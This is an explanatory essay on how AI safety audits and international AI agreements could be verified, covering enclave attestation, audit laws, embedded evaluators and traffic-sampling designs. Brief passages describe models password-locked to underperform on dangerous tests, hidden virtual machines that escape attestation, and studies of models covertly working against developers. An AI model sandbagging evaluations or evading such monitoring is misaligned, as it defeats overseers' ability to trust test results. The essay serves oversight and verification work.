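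Sakurai objects that TPMs have security flaws of their own and take 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report. The delay hardly matters in an audit that releases the key to the weights only once. The flaws are more serious, but Rezabek and colleagues point out that users still have the enclave's ordinary protection if the link to the TPM fails.

Proof of location also depends on trusting the company that owns the location. It would stop an evaluator from secretly moving a test out of Google's data centre, but it wouldn't reassure an evaluator who was worried about Google.

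### Endorsement by a second organisation

Sakurai's alternative, TEE Anchor, doesn't need a TPM. Every processor has a unique identifier, which a verifier can read from its attestation or from the maker's certificates. The organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate containing this identifier, and the verifier checks that it matches the one from the processor. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere fails the check, because the maker's certificate ties that key to a processor the organisation hasn't certified. The check takes about five milliseconds. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm enclaves, though Sakurai could test Arm's only in an emulator.

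Intel is developing its own version. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. According to a forum post by Intel moderator Benny_Intel, the first release of Intel's tool for making these statements extracts the machine identifiers that the statements need.

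An endorsement is only as trustworthy as the organisation that gives it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the developer endorses a server in its own building, the evaluator learns which server it is but not whether the developer has tampered with it. An endorsement from a public laboratory that keeps the server locked up would be much stronger evidence that the developer has not.

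An even simpler method for a single audit is for the developer to write one processor's identifier into the key broker's policy and refuse every other processor. Chuang and colleagues mention lists like this as a stricter alternative to checking location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain service, and received a master secret. Secret Network later introduced a list of approved machines. An audit gives up almost nothing by using such a list, because everybody knows in advance which server it will use, but a network that wants to admit strangers gives up a lot. The list doesn't help if someone compromises the approved server.

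### Minimum firmware versions

A key broker can refuse machines whose firmware has known flaws. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how the video player PowerDVD accepted outdated Intel machines because requiring users to update their firmware was impractical. Researchers ran the player on one of these machines, extracted the attestation keys, and used them to get the keys that protect Blu-ray films. Requiring updates is practical in an audit, since the parties only need to update one server.

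Newer firmware can also add checks. Asad and colleagues report that AMD's firmware now tests for one kind of memory tampering at startup and records the completed test in the attestation. AMD added this test in response to BadRAM, an earlier attack that needed only $10 of equipment.

However, the TEE.fail attack took keys even from fully updated machines. A verifier also can't rely on the firmware versions reported by AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used a software-only attack on these processors to forge valid reports for any firmware version. The parties should therefore agree on acceptable processor models as well as firmware versions.

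### Revocation

Once somebody discovers that a key has leaked, the maker can revoke it, and verifiers that check the maker's revocation list will reject new reports signed with that key. Sakurai warns that someone first has to notify the maker, which may then take time to act. An organisation that has endorsed the processor can withdraw its own certificate immediately, and in an audit the developer can delete the processor from the key broker's policy.

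Revocation works better for reports than for weights. If a regulator learns in June that the server behind a January report was compromised, it can stop relying on the report and ask for a new test. The developer can't take back weights that someone copied in January. The developer therefore has more reason to spend money on preventing an attack, while readers of the reports benefit more from a good system for correcting them.

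Revoking a stolen key also requires someone to notice the theft, which is difficult if the attack leaves no trace. TEE.fail affects whole generations of processors, so revoking one key leaves other servers with those processors just as vulnerable.

### Requiring two makers' chips to agree

Schnabl and colleagues' suggestion of repeating an audit on different makers' chips makes a false result harder to produce, but the weights have to go into both enclaves. If A and B are the events that an attacker breaks each enclave, then

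P(false result) = P(A and B)

P(stolen weights) = P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The earlier example assumed that each enclave independently had a 5% chance of being broken. Independence is doubtful because TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD hardware. Suppose instead that an attacker who breaks one enclave has an 80% chance of breaking the other.

| Arrangement | Chance of a false result | Chance of stolen weights |
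|---|---|---|
| One enclave | 5% | 5% |
| Two enclaves, independent | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two enclaves, 80% chance that the other breaks too | 4% | 6% |

In both cases, the second enclave adds exactly as much risk of theft as it removes risk of a false result: 4.75 percentage points if the two are independent, and one point if they aren't. This follows from the formulas whenever the enclaves are equally easy to break. If a theft does harm T, a false result does harm F, each enclave breaks with probability p, and both break with probability b, then adding the second enclave changes the expected harm by

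(p − b)(T − F).

Leaving aside its cost, the second enclave is therefore worth adding only if a false result would do more harm than a theft. The developer and the reader may well disagree about this, because stolen weights harm the developer, while a false safety report may harm the public.

To make a false report harder, the second enclave has to be held by someone other than the developer, because the developer is the party most likely to want a false result. However, whoever holds the enclave might steal the weights. Keeping it on the developer's premises, where the weights already are, would avoid this extra risk but add little evidence that the result is genuine.

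The two runs need processors from different makers, preferably with different hosts. An Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU doesn't count as two makers, because TEE.fail broke Intel's attestation and got past NVIDIA's as a result. Rival states may not trust any maker, and would then need ways to verify a result without trusted chips.

### Choosing safeguards for each host

For a closed model, protecting one enclave well usually makes more sense than adding another. Some precautions are easy enough to take in every audit: using current firmware, checking for revoked keys, and using a key broker that accepts only one named processor. The table lists the minimum that the parties should add to these precautions.

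| Host | Likely adversary | Minimum extra safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, or a cloud company it owns | The developer, which may want a better score or the secret prompts | Someone who answers to the evaluator watches the server from installation to shutdown |
| Evaluator | An employee or intruder who wants the weights | Someone who answers to the developer controls physical access to the server |
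| Independent cloud company | A technician, or a government that orders the company to help | Proof that the server is in the company's data centre; if a government is the worry, a host outside its reach |
| Neutral laboratory | An employee or intruder working for either side | The laboratory endorses the processor, and both sides are present whenever anyone opens the server |

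## Audit laws and voluntary commitments that could rely on these tools

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York law.

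### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and the Act's rules on public reporting.

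This audit checks a company's compliance. The Act doesn't prescribe any tests, and an auditor could complete the audit without querying the model. The auditor's report has to cover deviations from the rules, the company's internal controls, and the methods and information the auditor used.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These restrictions protect the weights, but readers have to rely on the auditor's word. An attested score could be released without revealing a trade secret.

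The developer publishes the auditor's report after making "appropriate redactions", and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Readers can't check whether the developer also reworded the text. To fix this, the auditor could make a cryptographic commitment to each paragraph separately, as an evaluator can with secret prompts, and publish a signed root. Anyone could then check the visible paragraphs against the root, and officials who later obtained a redacted paragraph could check it the same way. The Act already requires the lead auditor's signature, so this would add very little work.

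The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The Act doesn't set a minimum level of protection, such as one of RAND's security levels. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the part of the definition that covers stolen weights applies only if the theft leads to death or injury. An auditor could at least use key-release records to see which machines had received the weights.

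The Act's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to someone primarily to evaluate it. A developer can therefore put an unfinished model in an evaluator's enclave before release without publishing the report the Act requires for a deployment.

### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely track those in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The California and New York laws generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains, and the Illinois law adds independent verification.

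SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not require them to prove that a published score is genuine. An attested result would let readers check the score, and developers could use the same result in several jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is already meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code for general-purpose models.

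California has also started to regulate the evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether developers should have to host evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

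Standards for evaluators could reasonably require competence with these tools. An evaluator that can't reproduce a software build or recognise a debug setting in an attestation may approve whatever the developer shows it. A registry could also list each evaluator's public signing key so readers know which signatures to trust.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine developers that refuse.

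A Commission that used this power would face the same dilemma as MLCommons. An enclave in a public laboratory would avoid it if the Commission trusted the chips.

The Act recommends third-party evaluators but does not require them, according to NPR. The Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act, requires independent assessments in specified situations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it, which gives them a practical reason to comply.

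The Code excuses a signatory that has looked for a qualified outside evaluator and failed to find one. A developer might argue that no qualified evaluator could keep its weights safe. That argument is less convincing if the evaluator can run its tests in an enclave without ever holding the weights.

Signatories must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. Attestation can show that a particular enclave had the agreed protections, but it cannot show that a forgotten backup is protected. The Institute for Law and AI notes that the Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, so a theft of weights that injures nobody is more likely to be reported to the authorities in Europe than in Illinois.

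### The White House Accord and evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, and a company could show that it was keeping its pledge by publishing attested results or just by naming its auditor.

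Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more ambitious promise to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in mid-September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it, and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

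OpenAI began more cautiously. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
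- METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Depending on the assignment, the assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is much more than most evaluators get. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that this isn't what Altman promised.

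NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

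Embedded evaluators might learn of test runs that no attestation covers, and an enclave could provide evidence for what they report. OpenAI's arrangement includes a secure on-site environment, so the assessors could run an enclave there and publish results that don't depend entirely on their word. But attestation can't make up for the limits imposed by a list of approved employees.

### Four levels of assurance

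Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, which none of these arrangements does. The levels describe how much an audit can rule out about a whole company. They are separate from RAND's security levels and from the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues use.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | What could still escape | Rough cost |
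|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | API access for a few weeks, some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in policy | Practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access for months, staff interviews, internal records | Negligence, cherry-picked results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
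| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models for years, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification of systems, hardware and staff | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

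At AAL-1 the auditor largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor reproduces some of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

They consider the top two levels neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. One missing requirement for AAL-3 is compute accounting, which means tracking all of a company's computing power to show that none of it went into a large undisclosed training run. This is technically hard to do well. AAL-3 also needs cryptographic records of how a model was trained, automatic detection of changes in the model's behaviour, and auditors paid by someone other than the company they audit.

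AAL-4 adds tools that can withstand a company determined to cheat. These include hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, and open-source software, mathematically proven to work as specified, that records where models came from. Auditors would also take apart sample chips to look for tampering and make unannounced visits. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. OpenAI's programme falls far short of both, since AAL-3 includes continuous access to internal communications about safety and the authority to interview all relevant staff.

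The requirements for AAL-4 include hardware attestation, but an attested test alone doesn't reach that level, because the attestation gives strong evidence about one run and AAL-4 concerns everything the company does. Treating the test as sufficient would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from a sound finding about a part. An auditor might also examine the flagship model and miss a riskier internal one, or find the public API well defended while the training servers are exposed. Readers of the audit would be more likely to accept either error if it came with a verified score.

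Attested serving can help with one kind of abstraction error, assuming that the tested settings are still in use. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models. Attested serving would give stronger evidence that the two match.

### Should audit rules require technical verification?

Evaluators have little power to negotiate for good evidence. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "can almost dictate terms to them." An evaluator that insists on an attested run may lose the job to one that doesn't. If a law required the evidence, evaluators wouldn't have to ask for it and developers wouldn't gain by refusing.

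Confidentiality strengthens the case for these tools. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on their premises and redact the auditors' reports. Both restrictions are understandable, but each leaves readers with less to check. Hashes and signed results are among the few kinds of evidence that could still be available to them.

Hardly anyone has built systems for attested audits. Developers won't build them until somebody wants the results, and regulators are reluctant to require them while so few exist. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund the research and early pilots. The double-blind Gemini pilot was a start, but a legal deadline two or three years ahead would give developers a better reason to continue.

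A modest rule that doesn't mention enclaves might be enough. When a developer relies on an outside test to show that it has met a legal duty, the rule would require it to provide evidence that lets someone outside the company check which model ran, which test was used and what the result was.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, because a company just above the Illinois threshold would spend about 0.2% of its revenue on a $1 million audit, and attestation would be a small part of that cost. However, a developer that skips its Illinois audit risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so a cynical company might find the fine cheaper than a good audit. That is a reason to raise the penalties rather than accept weaker evidence.

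Requirements can also protect established companies from competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, warned of "regulatory moats" in a paper. The revenue threshold reduces this worry for small developers, but it doesn't help a company with revenues of $600 million that has to rent its enclaves from Google, a cloud provider that competes with it.

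Dependence on suppliers is a stronger objection. Only a handful of chipmakers supply enclaves for large models, and few cloud companies offer them at scale. If every audit relied on the same processors, an attack like TEE.fail would cast doubt on every result. A rule that specifies the required evidence rather than a technology lets developers use mathematical proofs or a second evaluator where these work. These alternatives mostly don't work yet for secret tests of closed models, so developers would often still need enclaves. Regulators should at least require the audit report to name the chip and the host, and plan to repeat audits when a chip's security is broken.

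The most serious objection is that narrow, verifiable tests could crowd out wider scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people and do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group's earlier report, *Assessing AI* (2025), argued for impartial investigations with no limits on their scope or on how investigators describe their findings.

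An attested test is trustworthy partly because its scope is fixed before it starts, so it can't be the kind of investigation that CDT wants. Some harms are also much easier to count than others, and it is easier to run a refusal benchmark in an enclave than to study there how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers. In the comparison by Brundage and colleagues, SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave out social harms such as addiction to AI, though they fully cover information security.

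Auditors have limited time and will probably spend it on whatever has the strictest legal requirements. A rule about evidence could therefore crowd out other questions, even though supporters can correctly reply that it applies to claims developers already make and doesn't prohibit those questions. The best protection is to require technical evidence only for test results and to give auditors separate authority to follow up anything else. Illinois partly does this by granting access to all reasonably necessary materials.

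Better proof of a bad result doesn't force anyone to act on it. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Illinois auditors must recommend improvements when they find material deviations, but the Act doesn't expressly require developers to adopt them. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, so a vague framework lowers the developer's risk of a penalty.

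### Who pays the auditor

Many evaluators are small organisations that depend on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press notes. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly forbade making payment depend on the results, and barred auditors from auditing a developer if either has a financial interest in the other. But its Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that helps sell a developer's products could audit that developer.

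The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture seems not to meet this condition because of its business relationship with Anthropic.

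METR accepts no payment from AI companies and was in talks to join Anthropic's programme with its own funding. But it needs free computing power and access to unreleased models, which it could lose, and it has disclosed that this need gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

With attestation, an auditor who wants to please a client can't change 141 harmful answers to 41 without breaking the signature. But the auditor could still choose easier prompts, or decide not to ask about an internal model that staff seem nervous about, and every hash would match. Attestation therefore doesn't guarantee an auditor's independence. To protect it, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that oversees auditors, modelled on the US body for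 accounting firms.

### One Illinois audit, requirement by requirement

Suppose the Illinois law covers Heron-2's developer. In its framework, the developer promises not to release a model that gives harmful answers to more than 4% of the 2,000 test prompts. It also promises that a safety committee will review the result before deciding whether to release the model. An evaluator runs the attested test, and later in 2028 the auditor checks the developer's compliance for the year.

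| What the Act covers | What the attested test can show | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | These weights scored 2.05% against a limit of 4% | Documents and expert judgement on whether the test and limit address catastrophic risk |
| Safeguards | The score with the filters on and off | Production settings, and interviews about exceptions |
| Review before release | The result existed by the logged date | Minutes, and interviews with the committee |
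| Security of unreleased weights | The evaluation key went only to an approved enclave | Inspection of other copies, staff access and buildings |
| Risks from internal use | How an internal version scored, if the developer submitted it | A full list of internal models and what each may do |
| Incident response and internal governance | Almost nothing | Incident records, interviews and staff complaints |
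| Public reports | The published score matches the signed one | A search for results that the developer left out |

The auditor can confirm the first row's score in minutes by checking the signatures. The transparency log dates the result to 25 February, and the developer released Heron-2 on 1 March, so the third row also looks fine. But the committee's meeting records show that it approved the release on 22 February, three days before there was a result to review. A member explains in an interview that everyone expected the model to pass.

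The score is genuine and the model passed, but the developer violated its framework. No attestation would have revealed this, because nothing went wrong inside the enclave. Without the log, the auditor might also have missed the violation, because the developer could have claimed that the test finished on 20 February.

The auditor should report the score and the late review as separate findings. The Act's standard is whether the developer has "substantially complied", and a single yes could hide that the committee approved the model without seeing the test.

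## Agreements between rival developers or states

The Illinois auditor and the developer may distrust each other, but they can use the same chips and cloud, and a court can punish either one for cheating. Rival states have no such court. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, China would have reason to doubt an attestation that depends on keys from Intel or NVIDIA, and the United States would have the same reason to doubt one that depends on keys from Huawei. Neither would give the other's inspectors free access to its data centres. A government that hosts the machines can also afford attacks far more expensive than the $1,000 ones of 2025, and it may be able to force a chipmaker to hand over its keys.

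*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) calls the state that has to show its compliance the "prover" and the state that checks it the "verifier". In many agreements, each state would be both.

### One promise and three things to check

Suppose both states promise not to deploy any model above an agreed level of capability until it has been tested. Nobody knows how capable a model is before testing it, so the agreement would have to cover every model or use a trigger that the states can measure beforehand, such as the amount of computing used in training.

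| What the verifier needs to know | What custody and reporting tools offer | What they leave open between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model is the one that took the test | A hash of the weights, attested serving | Whoever controls the chipmaker's keys can attest to a model that never ran |
| The result is genuine | A secret test in an enclave, a signed score | The same forgery, and models trained to hide their abilities |
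| No undeclared model is in use | Almost nothing | Other data centres, and spare capacity in the declared ones |

Hidden abilities are a problem even if the hardware works perfectly. A state could train its model to do badly on dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password. Every hash would match, and the enclave would accurately report a low score. Harack and colleagues list password-locked models like this among the problems that remain.

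Ruling out undeclared models is even harder, because the prover has to show that something doesn't exist. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this problem arises even inside a declared data centre. Gloria Z wrote this assessment of enclaves as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

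An attestation covers one virtual machine. The host's hypervisor can start a second one on the same hardware, running a different model, and neither virtual machine can detect the other. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the host diverts just 1% of this capacity, the hidden share does 10¹⁷ operations a second and reaches 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in

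10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. Everything the verifier sees in the meantime could be true.

Gloria Z finds no settled design for tightly limiting undeclared computing or for ensuring that the companies that certify the chips' keys can be trusted. The other weaknesses of enclaves, including physical attacks and side channels, look fixable in this account with years of testing and more openness from chipmakers. Companies such as Apple and Google already sell private AI services built on enclaves, so customers would pay for part of this work.

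That is plausible for measures like reproducible builds, which commercial customers want too. But few customers will pay for protection against the chipmaker's own government, and Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from defending against such extreme attackers. States would probably have to fund that protection themselves.

### Enclosures that both sides can check

Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem difficult by assuming that states can train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms may quickly make each chip more useful, and that the agreement might have to cover military and intelligence work.

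Much of the proposed solution is to move the checking away from the AI chip. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Taking apart a few dozen samples wouldn't help much, because there is no known way to prove that the remaining chips are identical. Inspectors can reliably image much simpler, older chips, so the two states could leave the AI chips unverified and surround them with simple equipment that both can examine.

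An enclosure here is a physical boundary around a group of machines, whereas an enclave relies on protections inside the chip. An enclosure might surround a pod of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together, or a whole data centre. Inspectors from both sides confirm that the equipment and wiring match an agreed plan. Cameras and other sensors then monitor for tampering, and the inspectors return at random times, when the verifier raises a challenge, or when the operator wants to change something. AI chips fail often, so visits for replacements could become a nuisance.

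Harack and colleagues suggest putting a data centre in a shipping container for militaries that want to hide the location of their computers from a rival. Both sides inspect the container at a shared facility, and the owner then takes it to a secret location while it continues to send evidence that nobody has opened it. They call the idea speculative. One problem is that the verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's location from when its sensors react.

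### Verifiable confidential computing

The enclosures are meant to support what Harack and colleagues call verifiable confidential computing. Ideally, the prover could keep all its computations secret and still prove later exactly what they were. The procedure uses two data centres.

The first belongs to the prover and trains and runs models as usual. As it does so, it produces commitments to the code and data it uses, and these go to the verifier. The commitments can come from the chips' confidential computing features or from special network equipment that records the traffic. A state could use both, so that a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

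The second data centre is in a neutral country, and both sides monitor it. The prover sends it the real data in encrypted form. Its machines check that the data matches the earlier commitments, run the verifier's secret tests, give both sides the result, and delete the data. Both states might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if the agreement collapses.

One variant suits the promise about testing especially well. Hardware in the prover's data centre encrypts each newly trained model with two keys, one from each state. The prover can't use the model until the verifier hands over its key after the test. This would make the test very hard to skip on monitored machines. Harack and colleagues also like the pressure it puts on the prover to resolve disputes quickly. But a government might see this as a rival holding its most expensive model hostage, so the variant is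 probably easier to negotiate for commercial models than for military ones.

The method requires the states to express every rule as something a computer can check, and it can't on its own verify a model that uses outside tools such as the internet. If the automatic tests can't settle a question, human assessors could examine the data and report a single yes or no. Because the assessors can't be made to forget what they have seen, in the most extreme version they would then live in isolation for years.

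### How ready it is

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them immediately and after five years of serious effort. These three are the hardest:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

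The promise about testing belongs in the first row, at least for models that run in data centres. The "yes" there is a forecast that depends on solving some open problems. Confidential computing may not withstand a state's attacks, and the cost and difficulty of the network equipment still need research. States could start building a neutral data centre now, but Harack and colleagues acknowledge that it faces security issues "with no publicly-known robust solutions". The first column of the table is therefore better established than the second.

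The verifier can combine two methods to find undeclared data centres. It can compare the prover's declarations with satellite images, intelligence and information about power use, since a large data centre is hard to hide from anyone studying the electricity grid. It can also count chips. If a state has a million AI chips and can account for 990,000, at most 10,000 are free for secret work.

The chip count is only useful if it is nearly complete. If a state with a million chips accounts for 80% of them, the count still misses 200,000, which is 20 times as many as in Gloria Z's data centre. Chips from a secret factory would not appear in the count either.

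### MIRI's low-trust design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), by Cankaya of MIRI's technical governance team, develops the idea of recording network traffic into a full design. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites specialists to point out errors. One of its sample rules, similar to the promise above, requires every AI system to be on an approved list before deployment, even for internal use.

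The design works like this:

1. Record the traffic. Equipment called a network tap copies everything that crosses the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world, including the prompts that go in and the answers that come out.

2. Commit to the records. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover sees the same hashes and recalculates them, to make sure the tap isn't sending out anything else. The prover keeps the full records, or a way to reproduce them, and a list of what each stretch of traffic contains.

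3. Select samples later. Weeks or months afterwards, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover couldn't have known which ones it would pick.

4. Repeat the computation. The prover puts the selected records into a secure facility with no outside network connection. Computers there check the records against the hashes, run the declared model again on the same inputs, and compare the outputs. They then check the rule itself, for example whether the model is on the approved list.

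5. Release only the agreed answer. At least three sets of computers do all this separately. One belongs to the prover, one to the verifier and one to a third party. If they agree and find no problem, the answer could be as short as a list of the hashes they checked. If they disagree, no result leaves the facility, and the two states investigate.

The prover fails outright if it can't produce a selected record or if the record doesn't match its hash. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the model, or a fault may have caused the difference.

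Unlike the neutral data centre, this secure facility sits inside the prover's own data centre. Secret data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, so a state should find this arrangement easier to accept. But every monitored data centre needs its own facility, and the prover has to guard each one against leaks to the verifier. Cankaya thinks a facility might need only three server racks.

Cankaya wants the prover to record everything that affects rounding, because rounding differences can make two honest runs diverge. The record would cover the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests ran together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this kind of exact replay on a four-billion-parameter model with unoptimised software, so it is not yet known how well it works on a frontier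 model.

### What random samples can catch

The odds work as they did for the inspector who opened 60 secret prompts to look for duds. If each check detects any cheating in its sample, 3,000 checks give the verifier a 95% chance of detecting cheating that affects one workload in 1,000. This holds however many workloads there are, so a large data centre doesn't need more checks than a small one.

Checks are much less likely to catch a state that uses its secret model sparingly. Cankaya describes a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If one request in a million goes to an untested model, that model handles about 17,000 requests a day, but 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. Repeating the checks every day for a year raises the chance to about 67%.

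Whether a 67% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on what the state could lose or gain. Cankaya assumes that a state wants to stay in the agreement and so can't risk being caught even once, in which case a moderate chance of detection can deter it. The same chance would deter a state much less if the secret model could give it a decisive advantage within a few months.

The verifier also has to be sure that a mismatch means cheating, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit and software can misjudge an unusual case. The agreement won't last long if the verifier treats every error as a violation, but excusing every error would let a cheat pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants the two states to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how an investigation would escalate, but leaves the details open.

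### Doing without trusted chips

Cankaya thinks researchers should stop prioritizing chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by slightly altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. This alteration adds no components, leaves the layout unchanged, and is nearly impossible to spot even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could trust, but succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

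In this design, each side relies on its own computers and uses the other's only as a check. The shared parts contain no chips. One is a splitter, made by fusing glass fibres so that light from one cable continues into two. Inspectors from either side can examine it under a microscope. Another is a link that lets light through in only one direction.

The verifier can even repeat the computation on AI chips that it doesn't trust. Its own simple device gives the chips the recorded inputs but not the output that the prover claims, so a sabotaged chip can't just return the expected answer.

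Low trust still requires a lot of physical inspection. The two sides would continuously monitor:

- who enters and leaves the data centre, and which devices they touch
- unusual radio signals or sound from the servers
- the cables that connect the taps and sensors
- the outer perimeter

The inspectors would also randomly check the splitters, one-way links, sensors, any seals, and who made each device. To make it harder for the verifier to recruit the inspectors as spies, the prover could require teams from varied backgrounds who watch one another.

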